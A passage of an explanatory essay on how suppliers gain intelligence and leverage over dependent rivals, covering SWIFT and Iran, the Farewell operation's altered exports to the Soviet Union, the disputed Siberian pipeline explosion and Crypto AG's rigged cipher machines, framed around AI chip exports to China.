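# Supply-chain dependence as a source of intelligence and leverage over rivals

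## How can a supplier watch or pressure a rival that depends on its technology?

Supply-chain dependence is one state's reliance on technology made by another state's firms. When the two states are rivals, the supplier can use that reliance to gather intelligence or apply pressure. In the early 1980s, according to American officials who took part, the United States passed altered technology to Soviet buyers who were secretly acquiring Western equipment. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence jointly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and rigged many of its products so that their codebreakers could read customers' messages. The same possibilities are now part of the American debate over selling China AI chips, the processors used to train and run AI models.

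*Supplier access* is the information about a customer that a supplier, or the supplier's government, gains through the supply relationship. *Leverage* is the ability to change a customer's behaviour or capability by stopping, limiting or secretly altering supply. Farrell and Newman (2019) showed in *Weaponized Interdependence* how states use commercial networks for both. A supplier can have one without the other. For example, a firm with many competitors may know its customers well but be unable to hurt them. *Denial* is refusing to sell a technology to a rival, usually through export controls. It uses leverage but tends to cut off access. *Self-reliance* is a state's ability to make the technology at home without a rival's parts, tools or services. It ends both the supplier's access and its leverage.

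### Four ways to learn from a customer

A supplier can learn about a rival from sales and licence records. An order gives the buyer's name, the model, the quantity and a delivery address, and if the seller's government requires an export licence, the application adds a stated end use. These records are strong evidence of identity and quantity, and reasonable evidence of location, at least on the day of delivery. They disclose little about methods, and the supplier has to infer intentions. For example, a laboratory that orders ten thousand processors where it used to order a hundred is probably planning something large. The supplier doesn't need to deceive anyone to get this information. Any deception tends to come from the buyer, who can order through a front company so that the records don't name the real customer.

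Technical support reveals more about a customer's methods. An engineer who installs a machine, reads its error logs or helps a customer's software run faster learns what the customer is doing, where the work is stuck and sometimes when it is due. Site visits also confirm a location. Support is a poor guide to quantity, since only customers with problems ask for help, and a wary customer can limit what the supplier learns by removing details from its requests or training its own staff. This relationship can also be open, although the customer may not expect the engineer's notes to reach a government.

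An *altered product* looks genuine, but someone has changed it so that it fails, misleads or leaks information. A leaking product usually contains a *backdoor*, a deliberate hidden weakness that lets someone other than the owner read or control the device. A backdoor in a communications device can expose intentions directly, because people write down their plans in messages they believe to be safe. Depending on what passes through the device, it can also expose identities, locations and methods. The supplier must hide the change, because a customer who discovers it will stop using the product or, worse for the supplier, keep using it to send false information. Secrecy also limits the public evidence about such operations, much of which comes from leaks, memoirs and partly declassified files.

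Some services run on the supplier's own computers, such as cloud computing, hosted email or a bank messaging network. Customers send data to those computers every time they use the service, so the supplier has a running record of who is using it, how much, roughly from where and, unless the customer has encrypted the data so that the supplier can't read it, what it contains. Farrell and Newman give the example of PRISM, a programme under which the US government could compel American technology companies to hand over records on people outside the United States. Michael Hayden, a former director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service, said of this advantage, "This is a home game for us." Customers know that the provider holds their data, but they may not know that a government is reading it. PRISM stayed secret until Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor,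 leaked documents in 2013.

A supplier that provides a service receives information for as long as the customer stays connected, whereas a hardware sale gives it information only at the time of sale. The buyer can later move the hardware, resell it or put it to a new use without telling the seller.

### Three kinds of leverage

In an open cut-off, the supplier stops selling, repairing or connecting, and the customer knows why. The threat works only if the customer has no alternative. Edward Fishman, a former State Department sanctions official, argues in *Foreign Affairs* (2026) that a country needs a near monopoly, not just market leadership. By Fishman's figures, the dollar is on one side of nearly 90 percent of foreign exchange transactions, the American designer Nvidia has more than 85 percent of the market for AI chips, and China refines roughly 90 percent of the world's rare earths,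 metals that many electronic and military products require. China's share means that it can threaten a cut-off of its own. Cut-offs are also hard to calibrate. Drezner, in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, notes that measures by the first Trump administration nearly bankrupted the Russian aluminium company Rusal and the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE, which the administration had neither expected nor wanted.

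A supplier can keep selling to a rival while secretly making the goods perform worse than the rival believes. The rival loses time and money, and may look for the fault in its own work. This limits what the rival can do, but it cannot win concessions, because a government that does not know it is under pressure has no reason to change its policy. A supplier that reveals the sabotage in order to bargain over it can no longer carry it on in secret.

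Suspicion can hurt a customer even without sabotage. A customer that fears hidden changes will inspect, delay or replace equipment that works well. The United States has had such fears about Chinese technology. Drezner describes how American officials came to see TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, as a security threat although its managers repeatedly denied that they would give user data to Beijing. Someone who helped write the 2018 law that widened American powers to review foreign investment said the worry was about what the Chinese government "theoretically" could do with the data. Washington also warned allies that it might stop sharing intelligence with them if they let Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, into their 5G mobile networks. A supplier has little control over such fears, however. They extend to products it has not tampered with, and they give the customer a reason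 to build its own version.

Claims about any form of leverage deserve some caution. Drezner points out that Russia got uneven results when it used its gas pipelines against neighbouring states, and that fears that China would exploit its place in medical supply chains during the COVID-19 pandemic proved exaggerated.

### Panopticons and chokepoints

Farrell and Newman study dependence in networks with hubs, which differs from ordinary trade dependence, where one country needs something another sells. They observe that many networks grow unevenly because new members prefer to connect where most others already are, since a connection is worth most there. A few hubs therefore end up handling a large share of the traffic. Businesses build these hubs for efficiency, and states later discover that they can use them.

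"Weaponized Interdependence" describes two powers a state can gain by controlling a hub that others must use. The *panopticon effect*, named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few observers could watch everyone else, is the power to gather information through the hub. The *chokepoint effect* is the power to shut others out of it. A large economy does not guarantee either power. The state needs legal authority over the hub, through physical possession or jurisdiction, and domestic institutions able to use that authority.

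The second condition explains some gaps in state power. The United States could watch other countries through the internet because it had legal authority over many of the main internet companies and an intelligence service equipped to collect from them. But it had no comparable body with the power to make those companies expel other countries, and successive administrations thought an open internet served American interests. In finance, the main bank messaging network was based in the European Union, but EU regulators were too fragmented to exploit this without unanimous agreement among member states.

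A hub is also harder to escape than a single seller. Drezner observes that a country can usually end its dependence on one partner more easily than it can leave a system that everybody else still uses. Some markets have no hub. Farrell and Newman give the example of oil, which comes from enough sellers that no single point controls it.

### The SWIFT case

Farrell and Newman's main example is SWIFT, the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication, a cooperative based near Brussels. SWIFT carries payment instructions between banks but "never touches money", as the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, explained in 2018. The banks that founded it in 1973 did not want to depend on a messaging system that a competitor, First National City Bank of New York (later Citibank), was developing. By 2016, according to Farrell and Newman, some 11,000 institutions in more than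 200 countries were sending over 6.5 billion messages a year through SWIFT.

Governments saw the intelligence value of SWIFT's records before SWIFT was willing to share them. In 1992 the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that combats money laundering, asked for access. SWIFT refused, comparing itself to a telephone operator. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 the US Treasury issued subpoenas, and SWIFT was poorly placed to resist because it kept a complete copy of its records at a data centre in Virginia. The resulting Terrorist Finance Tracking Program ran in secret until *The New York Times* disclosed it in 2006.

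The European Commission's *Joint Report from the Commission and the U.S. Treasury Department* (2013) lists the details a payment message may include, such as names, addresses, account numbers, amounts, dates, email addresses and phone numbers. These details are generally accurate because senders want their money to arrive. Investigators could tell that a suspect had moved when an account closed in one city and another opened elsewhere, or when the suspect started paying for repairs in a new place. They also learned about the finances of the Qods Force, the foreign-operations arm of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. After a 2011 plot to kill the Saudi ambassador in Washington, investigators used the data to trace a $100,000 transfer. By 2013 the programme had produced more than 3,000 reports for counter-terrorism authorities. The bodies responsible for the programme wrote this assessment and had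 an interest in keeping the programme going, but their description of the data is specific enough to be useful.

The same report shows how much the programme depended on legal authority. On 1 January 2010, SWIFT replaced its two identical archives with separate American and European processing zones. Subpoenas alone could no longer maintain the full programme, so Washington had to negotiate. The European Parliament rejected the first agreement. A later version, in effect from August 2010, limited searches to people with a suspected link to terrorism and required Europol, the EU's police agency, to check each American request for data.

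The United States and the EU then used SWIFT to put pressure on Iran. In 2010 nineteen Iranian banks and twenty-five other Iranian institutions relied on it. In January 2012 a campaign group called United Against Nuclear Iran accused SWIFT of helping to finance Iran's nuclear programme, and in February the Senate Banking Committee adopted language that would have allowed sanctions on SWIFT itself. The EU then prohibited messaging services to the Iranian banks on its sanctions list. Swift (2012) announced on 15 March that it would disconnect those banks two days later, which its chief executive called "extraordinary and unprecedented". Farrell and Newman doubt that the EU or the United States would have managed this alone, because the EU acted under American pressure and the United States would have struggled against united European opposition.

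The cut-off hurt Iran's economy, but it is hard to say by how much. *SWIFT Sanctions* (Dubowitz, 2018), a memo by an advocate of the measure, quotes an estimate that the economy shrank by 5.8 percent in 2012, but oil sanctions tightened in the same period. The nuclear negotiations are better evidence of leverage. Iran's negotiators made ending the SWIFT ban a priority, and the 2015 agreement included reconnection. In 2018, after the United States left that agreement, SWIFT dropped major Iranian banks again under threat of American sanctions, this time against the EU's wishes.

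Disconnecting a rival also reduces what the supplier can learn about it, because a bank that cannot send messages through SWIFT leaves no new ones there to read. The Treasury could still search the data it had already collected, and the European Commission describes cases in which data three or more years old proved valuable, but old data becomes less useful as accounts and people change. Iranian payments continued, some of them by methods that bypass any hub a foreign government can subpoena. Dubowitz quotes one researcher who found companies falling back on *hawala*, an informal system in which brokers settle debts among themselves, and a radio reporter who described earnings being brought home as cash in suitcases.

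The loss was partial, however. The $100,000 payment in the ambassador plot came from a bank outside Iran, so the hub could expose Iranian activity even when no Iranian bank appeared in the message. Some visibility of this kind has survived the exclusions. *Iranian Shadow Banking* (2025), an analysis by FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crimes unit, draws on reports that American banks filed about suspected sanctions evasion. It identified about $9 billion of potential Iranian activity in 2024 that had passed through US correspondent accounts, which foreign banks hold with American ones to make dollar payments. Iran's exchange houses and foreign front companies still needed dollars, and these accounts serve as a hub for dollar payments. The figure excludes money that moved where no American bank could see it, and nobody can calculate that amount from the visible part.

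American officials had feared a bigger loss. According to Dubowitz, the Treasury warned senators in January 2012 that if the United States imposed sanctions on SWIFT, it could lose the cooperative's help in tracking terrorist money everywhere. That did not happen. Dubowitz was arguing for a position, but the European Commission's *On the joint review of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022) confirms that the data programme was still running a decade later. Repeated exclusions could also, more slowly, drive banks to other networks. SWIFT cut off seven Russian banks in March 2022, according to the Banque de France's *SWIFT, a key player at the heart of financial transactions* (2022). Brian O'Toole, a former Treasury official, told CBS News during the debate over excluding Russia that politicising the system gives others an incentive to develop alternatives. If they succeed, whoever monitors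 the system will lose sight of traffic unrelated to the original target.

### Where the chokepoints in AI chips are

Several companies in several countries contribute to an AI chip. A designer, most often Nvidia in the United States, designs the circuits but usually owns no factory. A contract manufacturer prints them onto silicon wafers. For the most advanced chips this is nearly always TSMC, whose main plants are in Taiwan. TSMC relies on machines from the Netherlands, the United States and Japan, and only the Dutch firm ASML sells the extreme-ultraviolet equipment that prints the finest patterns. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips placed beside it that supply data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American company Micron dominate that market. Packaging then joins the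 processor and memory on a shared base so that they work as one unit. TSMC does most of this too, largely in Taiwan. China has firms at each stage, led by Huawei in design and SMIC in manufacturing, but export controls restrict their access to the best foreign tools and memory.

No single country owns this chain, so American control over it resembles the 2012 action against Iran more than a refusal to sell. The United States has direct authority over its own designers and toolmakers. Through its export rules, it also claims authority over many chips that foreign factories make with American software or equipment, and the Commerce Department has a licensing office to apply those rules. The Dutch, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese governments can make the rules much easier or much harder to enforce. With their cooperation, the United States meets both of Farrell and Newman's conditions for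 a chokepoint. The panopticon is weaker because customers who own their chips outright can use them without sending any work through the supplier's computers, whereas every SWIFT message must pass through SWIFT's.

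## What did the Farewell operation do to Soviet technology buying, and what is proven?

Computers were a comparable chokepoint in the 1970s. Soviet engineers trailed the West in computers and microelectronics by more than a decade. The main producing countries coordinated their exports through COCOM, a committee founded in 1949 that kept a common list of goods none would sell to communist countries without a special exception.

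American officials used the Soviet lag in technology in two ways. In 1974 they limited the computers that Moscow could buy. From 1982, by their own account, they slipped faulty goods to the Soviet agents who were stealing restricted technology. "Farewell" was the French code name for Vladimir Vetrov, the KGB officer whose documents made the second operation possible.

Most of what is publicly known about the faulty goods comes from one participant, Gus Weiss. His article in a CIA journal, *Duping the Soviets* (1996), described a plan that he had proposed himself while on the staff of the National Security Council. He had also run the study behind the 1974 export rules, so he had a stake in both the rules and the plan.

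### The 1974 limits on computer sales

In late 1973 President Nixon asked which computers the United States could prudently sell to communist countries. Weiss and his colleagues assumed that Moscow, short of foreign currency, would spend it on the most powerful machines it could get, which governments also used for nuclear weapons calculations and cryptography. The study concluded that American firms would gain little from the sales and that the security risk was great.

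Nixon accepted its recommendations on 14 March 1974. Weiss summarized the decision as prohibiting exports of the largest computers and closing the West as an open source. The White House's *National Security Decision Memorandum 247* (1974) is less absolute. It raised the ceiling for routine approval from a processing rate of 8 million bits per second to 32 million. Officials would review faster machines case by case and approve them only for demonstrably peaceful uses. The memorandum kept restrictions on the know-how and equipment needed to design and produce computers. Moscow could therefore buy better ordinary machines than before, but had little prospect of buying the most powerful ones or the means to make them.

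Lawful sales under these rules also gave Washington information. A week earlier, in the White House's *National Security Decision Memorandum 246* (1974), Nixon had kept the requirement for information on who would use controlled goods and for what purpose. Washington could not reliably learn either from covert purchases.

### How the buying went underground

Soviet technology espionage predated the 1974 memorandum. The KGB had set up Directorate T in 1970 to collect Western science and technology, and its operating arm, Line X, was already at work when détente brought Soviet delegations to American factories. According to Weiss, about a third of one 100-person agricultural delegation were known or suspected intelligence officers. A visitor to Boeing put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples. Leading figures in the Soviet computer industry obtained visas to visit a small watch company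 on Long Island. Three days before arriving, they asked to add nearly every American computer and semiconductor firm to the itinerary, which left the Defense Department no time to object.

American refusals to sell technology gave the KGB and the other Soviet intelligence services more to collect. The CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982) describes how the Soviet State Committee for Science and Technology allocated scarce hard currency for lawful purchases. When the committee could not get something openly, it passed the task to the intelligence services. Soviet industry still depended on Western technology, but the suppliers no longer knew they were supplying it.

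The Insider's *Stealing for the Soviet Union* puts more of the blame on lax enforcement. During détente some COCOM members relaxed their approach to the embargo, and Soviet agents took advantage by setting up front companies, most often in Austria, which had an estimated hundred. These firms bought equipment lawfully from manufacturers such as IBM and Siemens. Some posed as service centres or research institutes registered in Yugoslavia, then diverted the goods to East Germany, Poland or the Soviet Union. This explanation is compatible with the CIA's, because the embargo gave Moscow a reason to buy covertly and weak enforcement made that easier.

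The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) describes two large programmes. In one, the Military Industrial Commission, which oversaw Soviet weapons development, sought single samples, blueprints and documents, with about half a billion roubles a year (roughly $1.4 billion) set aside for them. In the other, the Ministry of Foreign Trade and the intelligence services diverted manufacturing equipment in bulk for use on production lines. Over about a decade, Soviet buyers acquired more than 2,500 pieces of Western equipment for making microelectronics. Some of the collecting had little to do with Western denial of technology, however, since about 90 percent of the roughly 100,000 documents that the first programme gathered each year were unclassified.

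American officials saw little of this. Weiss recalls that in the early 1970s American intelligence agencies had no instructions to collect information on technology theft and few, if any, sources. Officials who suspected an organised campaign got replies such as "no evidence" and "not usual Soviet practice". Still, the Commerce Department once caught a dummy company trying to obtain an embargoed computer, and officials filled the shipping container with sandbags instead. Under President Carter, the CIA began reporting that Western computers were reaching the Soviet defence industry. Between March 1974 and the summer of 1981, the United States had some evidence of the effort but did not know how large it was, who ran it or what they wanted next.

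That ignorance distorted American estimates of Soviet strength. According to *Farewell Dossier* (Oleson, 2024), the documents that arrived in 1981 showed that Soviet computing was much further behind the West than the CIA had believed possible. Honest licence applications might have corrected the error earlier, but Moscow had good reason to conceal military uses.

### Vladimir Vetrov's documents

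Vetrov was an engineer the KGB sent to Paris in 1965 to obtain technology. In 1970, by Oleson's account, he crashed a car while drunk and asked a French acquaintance, Jacques Prévost, to help him hide the accident from Soviet officials. Prévost was a senior employee of an electronics company and also worked with the DST, France's counter-espionage service. Vetrov then returned to Moscow to evaluate the material that Line X sent home, which gave him a view of the whole programme. He contacted Prévost again in 1980 and offered to spy. He did not ask for money. From spring 1981 he delivered documents, at times by exchanging shopping baskets in a Moscow market with the wife of a French military attaché.

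President Mitterrand told President Reagan about the source at a summit in Ottawa in July 1981, and the material reached the CIA in August. Weiss counted 4,000 documents, while Oleson reports about 4,000 pages. The material identified more than 200 Line X officers (250 according to Oleson) at ten KGB stations abroad and provided more than 100 leads on people those officers had recruited.

Accounts also differ on how well Line X had done. Weiss wrote that it had met between two-thirds and three-quarters of its collection requirements. The Office of the Secretary of Defense reported that all Soviet collectors together satisfied about one-third of the Military Industrial Commission's requirements each year. These figures probably measure different things. The lower one covers every collector over a single year, and unmet requests stayed on the list, so collectors would eventually have met a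 larger share. Both figures appear to come from Soviet records in which officials reported on their own success.

The unmet requests were the most useful part for American planners because they showed what the Soviets still lacked and how much they would pay for it, whereas sales records show past purchases. Soviet design bureaus asked for specific items, and the Military Industrial Commission compiled these requests into a shopping list with a budget for each one. It allotted more than 50,000 roubles (about $140,000) for documents on the control system of the American space shuttle, and more than 1.25 million roubles for a Mark 46 torpedo. Entries could name the Western firm, and sometimes the person, that had the item.

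### Weiss's plan

In January 1982 Weiss took his proposal to William Casey, the Director of Central Intelligence. He suggested giving Line X some of the products it was looking for, altered to seem genuine on arrival and fail later, before taking the obvious step of arresting or expelling the officers named in Vetrov's documents. Casey liked the idea and Reagan was enthusiastic.

The CIA team began by comparing the shopping list with export licence applications and other intelligence to work out how to get altered goods into the KGB's supply. American companies helped prepare the items. The FBI handled the work inside the United States and the CIA handled it abroad. Ordinary supplier records played a supporting role, since the licence applications became much more useful once the team knew what Line X wanted.

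The goods also had to survive inspection. In The Moscow Times' *KGB Veteran Denies CIA Caused '82 Blast*, KGB veteran Mikhail Leontyev says that Soviet officials thoroughly checked their secret purchases. A product that failed at once would have been useless to the CIA, so the fault had to appear after the buyer trusted it. Oleson repeats historian Derek Leebaert's example, in which the president of Texas Instruments let Soviet agents intercept one of the company's chip-testing machines in Rotterdam. The machine had been altered to work as expected for the first few months.

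Weiss argued that the operation "would succeed even if compromised". If a double agent warned the KGB, the Soviets would start to doubt everything Line X had collected over years of theft and would probably reject good equipment along with the bad, even if the United States delivered nothing more.

This reasoning is plausible, but it assumes that Soviet engineers had no easy way to tell sound goods from altered ones. Where they had a reliable test, they would have lost only the time needed to run it once the operation was exposed. Weiss's claim that the United States "could not lose" also left out the danger to the source. If the KGB had found faults in the items on its secret list, it would have looked for whoever had leaked the list. According to Oleson, French officials were upset when Weiss briefed them and thought the operation reckless.

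Vetrov was instead lost as a source after he stabbed a man to death in Moscow and wounded the woman who was with him. Investigators later discovered his spying, and the Soviet authorities executed him in 1983. Weiss places the stabbing at about the time of the meeting with Casey, and Oleson dates Vetrov's disappearance to February 1982, but Air & Space Forces Magazine gives November. If the earlier date is right, the CIA carried out almost the whole operation with a shopping list that nobody could update.

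### The evidence for the altered goods

According to Weiss, altered computer chips got into Soviet military equipment, a gas pipeline operator installed flawed turbines, and defective plans disrupted production at chemical plants and a tractor factory. Weiss also says the Pentagon supplied misleading information about stealth aircraft, space defence and tactical aircraft.

The existence of the operation is fairly well supported. Weiss, who took part in it, described it in the CIA's own journal, and the trade magazine *Aviation Week and Space Technology* had reported parts of it in 1986. Thomas Reed gave a similar account in a 2004 memoir, *At the Abyss*. These sources are not fully independent, because Reed served with Weiss on the National Security Council staff and Weiss introduced his own account by referring to the magazine. According to Reed, nobody wrote memoranda of the discussions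 about how to use Vetrov's material, so declassification may never settle the matter.

Evidence for the effects of the sabotage is much weaker. Weiss named no chemical plant or tractor factory and gave no dates or estimates of lost output. It is also unclear how the CIA could have known what happened inside those factories, particularly after Vetrov's arrest. Weiss himself described Soviet plants as badly organised, with poor quality control, so even their managers would have found it hard to tell the effects of sabotage from ordinary breakdowns.

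One of Weiss's examples is doubtful. He wrote that the Soviet space shuttle was a rejected NASA design, citing a conversation with NASA's administrator. Yet the Office of the Secretary of Defense reported in 1985 that NASA documents were saving Soviet industry years of research on a shuttle very similar to the American one. That suggests the Soviets had learned from the design NASA actually built. Oleson adds that the supposedly rejected design never flew, but the Soviet shuttle Buran flew successfully without a crew in 1988.

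The participants also disagree about whether Moscow found out. Weiss wrote that the Soviets never detected the programme, while Reed wrote that they eventually realised they had been stealing bogus technology and could no longer tell which equipment was sound. Oleson, drawing on an online documentary, reports that Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, warned the KGB that the shuttle data might be a plant. Without Soviet records of equipment that engineers tested, withdrew or abandoned, the harm from both the faults and the suspicion is hard to measure.

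### The pipeline explosion

Reed also claimed in his memoir that the KGB tried to steal pipeline control software from a Canadian company after the United States refused to sell similar software to Soviet pipeline authorities. By his account, American intelligence, warned by Vetrov's information, altered the program with the company's help. As quoted in The Moscow Times' *CIA Sabotage 'Helped Crush Soviet Economy'*, Reed wrote that the program was designed to run normally for a time and then reset pump speeds and valve settings, raising the pressure beyond what the joints and welds could bear. He called the result "the most monumental non-nuclear explosion and fire ever seen from space".

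There are some reasons to take Reed seriously. He joined the National Security Council staff in January 1982, so he was in the White House when the blast supposedly took place. He recalled that infrared satellites detected it and that military officers feared a missile launch or a small nuclear explosion until Weiss told colleagues not to worry. Reed also said that the CIA had approved publication of the details. But that approval doesn't confirm the story, since the agency may only have had no objection to publication.

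Weiss's article casts doubt on Reed's account. It mentions turbines on a gas pipeline but not software or an explosion, although the explosion would have been by far the operation's greatest success. Secrecy rules could explain the omission. Weiss died in November 2003, a few months before Reed's memoir came out, so he could not answer questions about it.

The dates are another difficulty. Reed told an interviewer that the explosion happened in the summer of 1982, while other accounts place it anywhere from April to late October. In remarks quoted by Oleson, he also said the software was set to run for four or five months before causing trouble. Weiss proposed the plan only in January, so even if Soviet engineers had installed the altered program that month, the fault would not have appeared until May or June. For a summer explosion, the CIA would have had to alter the software, the KGB to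 steal it, and Soviet engineers to check and install it, all within a few months.

Vasily Pchelintsev, who headed the KGB office in the Tyumen region of Siberia in 1982, called Reed's account "rubbish". He told The Moscow Times about an accident that April, about 50 kilometres from the city of Tobolsk. He said builders had left out a bend that would have let the pipe expand and contract, and had not fitted weights to hold it down in marshy ground. On a warm day the pipe rose to the surface and expanded. At night it shrank and snapped, and the resulting fire spread to a parallel pipeline 12 metres away. Pilots saw the blaze from the air. Chelyabinsk went without gas for a day, until repairs were complete.

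Pchelintsev had a motive to deny a CIA success, and he was describing the findings of a Soviet government commission. But his account is specific, and in it he admits to bad construction work and an accident that Moscow had kept quiet. It also conflicts with Reed's on the most important points. The damaged lines did not carry gas to Western Europe, so a day's interruption would not have cost the Soviet Union export earnings on the scale of the billions of dollars that Oleson reports. An October date would leave more time for the sabotage to work, but Pchelintsev, the local KGB chief, knew of no other gas explosion in the region that year.

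Later researchers have found no evidence to support the story. The National Security Archive's *Agent Farewell and the Siberian Pipeline Explosion* (2013) presented the explosion as fact, then acknowledged that it relied largely on Reed. The archive, a private group that campaigns for declassification, had found no government documents despite filing requests for them. According to Oleson, the government had still released nothing to confirm the story by 2024. Thomas Rid, a scholar of cyber conflict, found no matching media reports from 1982 and judged the evidence "so thin and questionable that it cannot be counted as a proven case". An Inside Story review of Rid's later book adds that declassified Soviet accounts of computer sabotage do not mention the episode, and that technical experts thought it almost impossible to hide such a program in the basic software of 1982.

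There is testimony for a pipeline fire in April 1982, but only Reed's recollection connects any explosion to American software. The Canadian part of the story has no documentary support either. The episode should not be used as evidence of what altered exports can do, although writers still cite it that way.

### The expulsions

The best-supported result of Vetrov's documents was the expulsion and exposure of Soviet intelligence officers, not any effect of altered goods. Casey sent his deputy to Europe to brief NATO governments, and according to Weiss, the briefings led to the expulsion or exposure of about 200 Soviet intelligence officers and their sources. Oleson gives similar figures, reporting that France expelled 47 people, other countries expelled about 150 Line X officers over the next year, and the KGB hurriedly withdrew another 200. The Office of the Secretary of Defense confirms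 mass expulsions from Paris in 1983. It estimated that Directorate T had nearly 300 officers on foreign assignment, so even the lower total of about 200 was a heavy loss.

Western governments hindered the sabotage when they expelled the Soviet officers, because altered products had been reaching Soviet factories through them. Casey had initially left the officers in place for that reason. After the expulsions, the United States could also no longer watch known officers to learn what they were seeking.

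Weiss probably overstated the damage when he wrote that the heart of Soviet technology collection "crumbled and would not recover". The Office of the Secretary of Defense reported in 1985 that Soviet collectors were meeting about 50 percent more requirements a year than in the late 1970s. It expected them to meet more than 5,000 from 1981 to 1985, up from about 3,500 in the previous five years. Part of that increase came before the expulsions. But the KGB was only one collector. The GRU, Soviet military intelligence, had some 1,500 officers abroad whose duties included technical collection. For five important defence ministries, it had probably met between two and ten times as many requirements as the KGB, and Weiss acknowledged that some GRU officers had escaped exposure.

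Covert trade continued too. In 1983 customs officers in Hamburg intercepted 50 tons of parts for an advanced American computer, and ten days later Swedish officers seized another 100 tons. The buyers had acquired the parts lawfully and shipped them through a private firm in South Africa. The Insider recounts that in 1987 Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk of Norway were found to have knowingly sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled machine tools for making quieter submarine propellers. Their paperwork named a civilian plant as the recipient. Norwegian investigators found that Japanese and European companies had been making forbidden sales since the mid-1970s. Vetrov's documents had exposed many of the Soviet officers, but Western governments were still discovering parts of the trade more than five years later.

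### A source inside the buyer

The United States learned what Line X wanted from Vetrov, a KGB officer who had volunteered his help to the French, and not from being a supplier. American agencies had had few sources of their own for the previous seven years, and no export policy could reliably have produced a source like him. Without his list, the CIA would have had to guess which products to alter and where to leave them, and the altered goods could easily have reached ordinary customers.

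Theft also gave the CIA advantages it would not have had in lawful trade. A lawful buyer whose turbine fails can call the manufacturer, demand a replacement or sue, and other customers soon hear about it. Line X could not ask an American company why a stolen chip had stopped working. An American exporter caught selling sabotaged goods under licence would have risked its business everywhere, whereas a company that helped to deceive thieves risked much less. The operation is therefore weak evidence that a seller could sabotage a rival through open sales. It is more relevant to covert purchases that evade an export ban, such as the smuggling of AI chips into China.

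The Soviet Union still depended on Western technology despite its covert buying, which made the plan possible. Soviet engineers could copy some Western machines, including IBM's, but not the most advanced ones. Roald Sagdeev, a former science adviser to Mikhail Gorbachev, wrote in 1994 that the Soviet Union trailed the West by 15 years in computers and microelectronics and had never built its own supercomputer. Line X had not obtained the designs for one. Weiss credits the 1974 limits with stopping Western help, though Soviet industry's own weaknesses probably mattered at least as much.

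## How did the CIA and West German intelligence read messages through Crypto AG?

The CIA half-owned Crypto AG, whose machines more than 120 countries bought to protect their diplomatic and military messages. The CIA and its West German counterpart, the BND, decided which countries got strong machines and which got weak ones. Ownership gave the CIA a more dependable way to learn about the company's customers than it had with Soviet buyers in 1982, when it knew what they wanted only because a KGB officer had offered his help.

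A *readable machine* is a cipher machine whose messages the supplier's codebreakers can decrypt. Until the mid-1960s, the American arrangement with Crypto AG denied unreadable machines to certain countries. The NSA then began designing readable machines, which the company sold as improvements.

Most of the detail comes from two secret histories that reached journalists: a 96-page account that CIA historians completed in 2004 and an oral history that German intelligence officials compiled in 2008. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020) described both in The Washington Post. Neither agency would comment, but American and German officials did not dispute that the documents were genuine. The founders of Crypto Museum, a Dutch online museum of cipher machines, advised the journalists on technical matters and published a longer account, *Operation RUBICON*, named after the operation's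 later code name.

Some of the evidence is independent of the leak. For *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), GPDel, the Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services, questioned 32 current and former officials and read Swiss intelligence files. The files confirmed that American and German intelligence had owned the company and that it exported weak devices. The committee also accepted the CIA history as authentic, though it found errors in the passages about Switzerland. There are also official American records for the 1950s. *The CIA rigged foreign spy devices for years* (Kornbluh, 2020) notes that the NSA has released censored letters between the company's founder and his American contact. The ownership and the rigging are therefore well established, but the figures for how many messages the agencies read come only from the leaked histories, whose writers were describing their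 own side's success.

### Hagelin's deal with Friedman

Boris Hagelin, a Russian-born Swedish engineer, made his fortune from the M-209, a hand-cranked cipher machine that American troops carried in the Second World War. A typewriter factory in Syracuse, New York, built about 140,000 of them. Demand collapsed after the war, and Hagelin sold only 54 machines in 1947. But he was working on a better model, the CX-52, whose irregular wheel movements defeated existing codebreaking methods. This alarmed American codebreakers. They had lost the ability to read Soviet messages when Moscow changed its ciphers in 1948, and most of the countries whose messages they could still read used Hagelin's equipment.

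William Friedman, the US Army's leading codebreaker and later the NSA's chief cryptologist, had been friends with Hagelin since the 1930s. In January 1950 he proposed that Hagelin sell secure machines only to countries Washington approved, and weaker ones to everybody else, in return for about $700,000. According to Miller, the two men shook hands on the deal over dinner at a Washington club in 1951. Friedman's superiors distrusted Hagelin and twice rejected the plan, but Hagelin kept to it. He told the Americans who his customers were, and in 1952 he sent Friedman a nearly finished CX-52 to examine.

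Hagelin felt loyal to the United States, but Washington could also pressure him because it had large stocks of surplus M-209s and could ruin his sales by releasing them. He opened Crypto AG in Switzerland in 1952, having moved his business there partly because Swedish intelligence would not approve sales to countries such as Egypt and Indonesia. He did not always keep to his informal deal with the Americans. In 1957, with unsold CX-52s piling up, he secretly sold 347 of them to countries on the American denial list.

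### The 1960 licence

The CIA put the arrangement in writing on 10 November 1960. Hagelin could sell anything to NATO members, Switzerland and Sweden, and a chart attached to the agreement showed what he could sell to other countries. The CIA compensated him for the sales he would lose, with $600,000 plus $75,000 a year according to Crypto Museum, or $855,000 plus $70,000 a year according to Miller. It also paid $10,000 a year towards selling in countries that might be unprofitable but whose messages the NSA wanted to read.

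Hagelin steered customers towards weaker models, because a country that he refused outright would probably have bought from someone else. He stopped advertising the CX-52 south of the Mexican border. He also persuaded Brazil to exchange its random-tape machines, which were unbreakable if used correctly, for a model whose messages could be read. The NSA and CIA agreed to rewrite the instruction manuals to give different customers different advice on operating the machines securely, which meant that a customer could own a fairly good machine and still use it badly.

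By the mid-1960s customers wanted electronic machines. The NSA feared that these would make unbreakable ciphers common, but Crypto AG's engineers had almost no experience with electronics and needed outside help. Peter Jenks, an NSA analyst, realised that a circuit could appear to produce an endless random stream while repeating itself often enough for the agency's computers to find the pattern.

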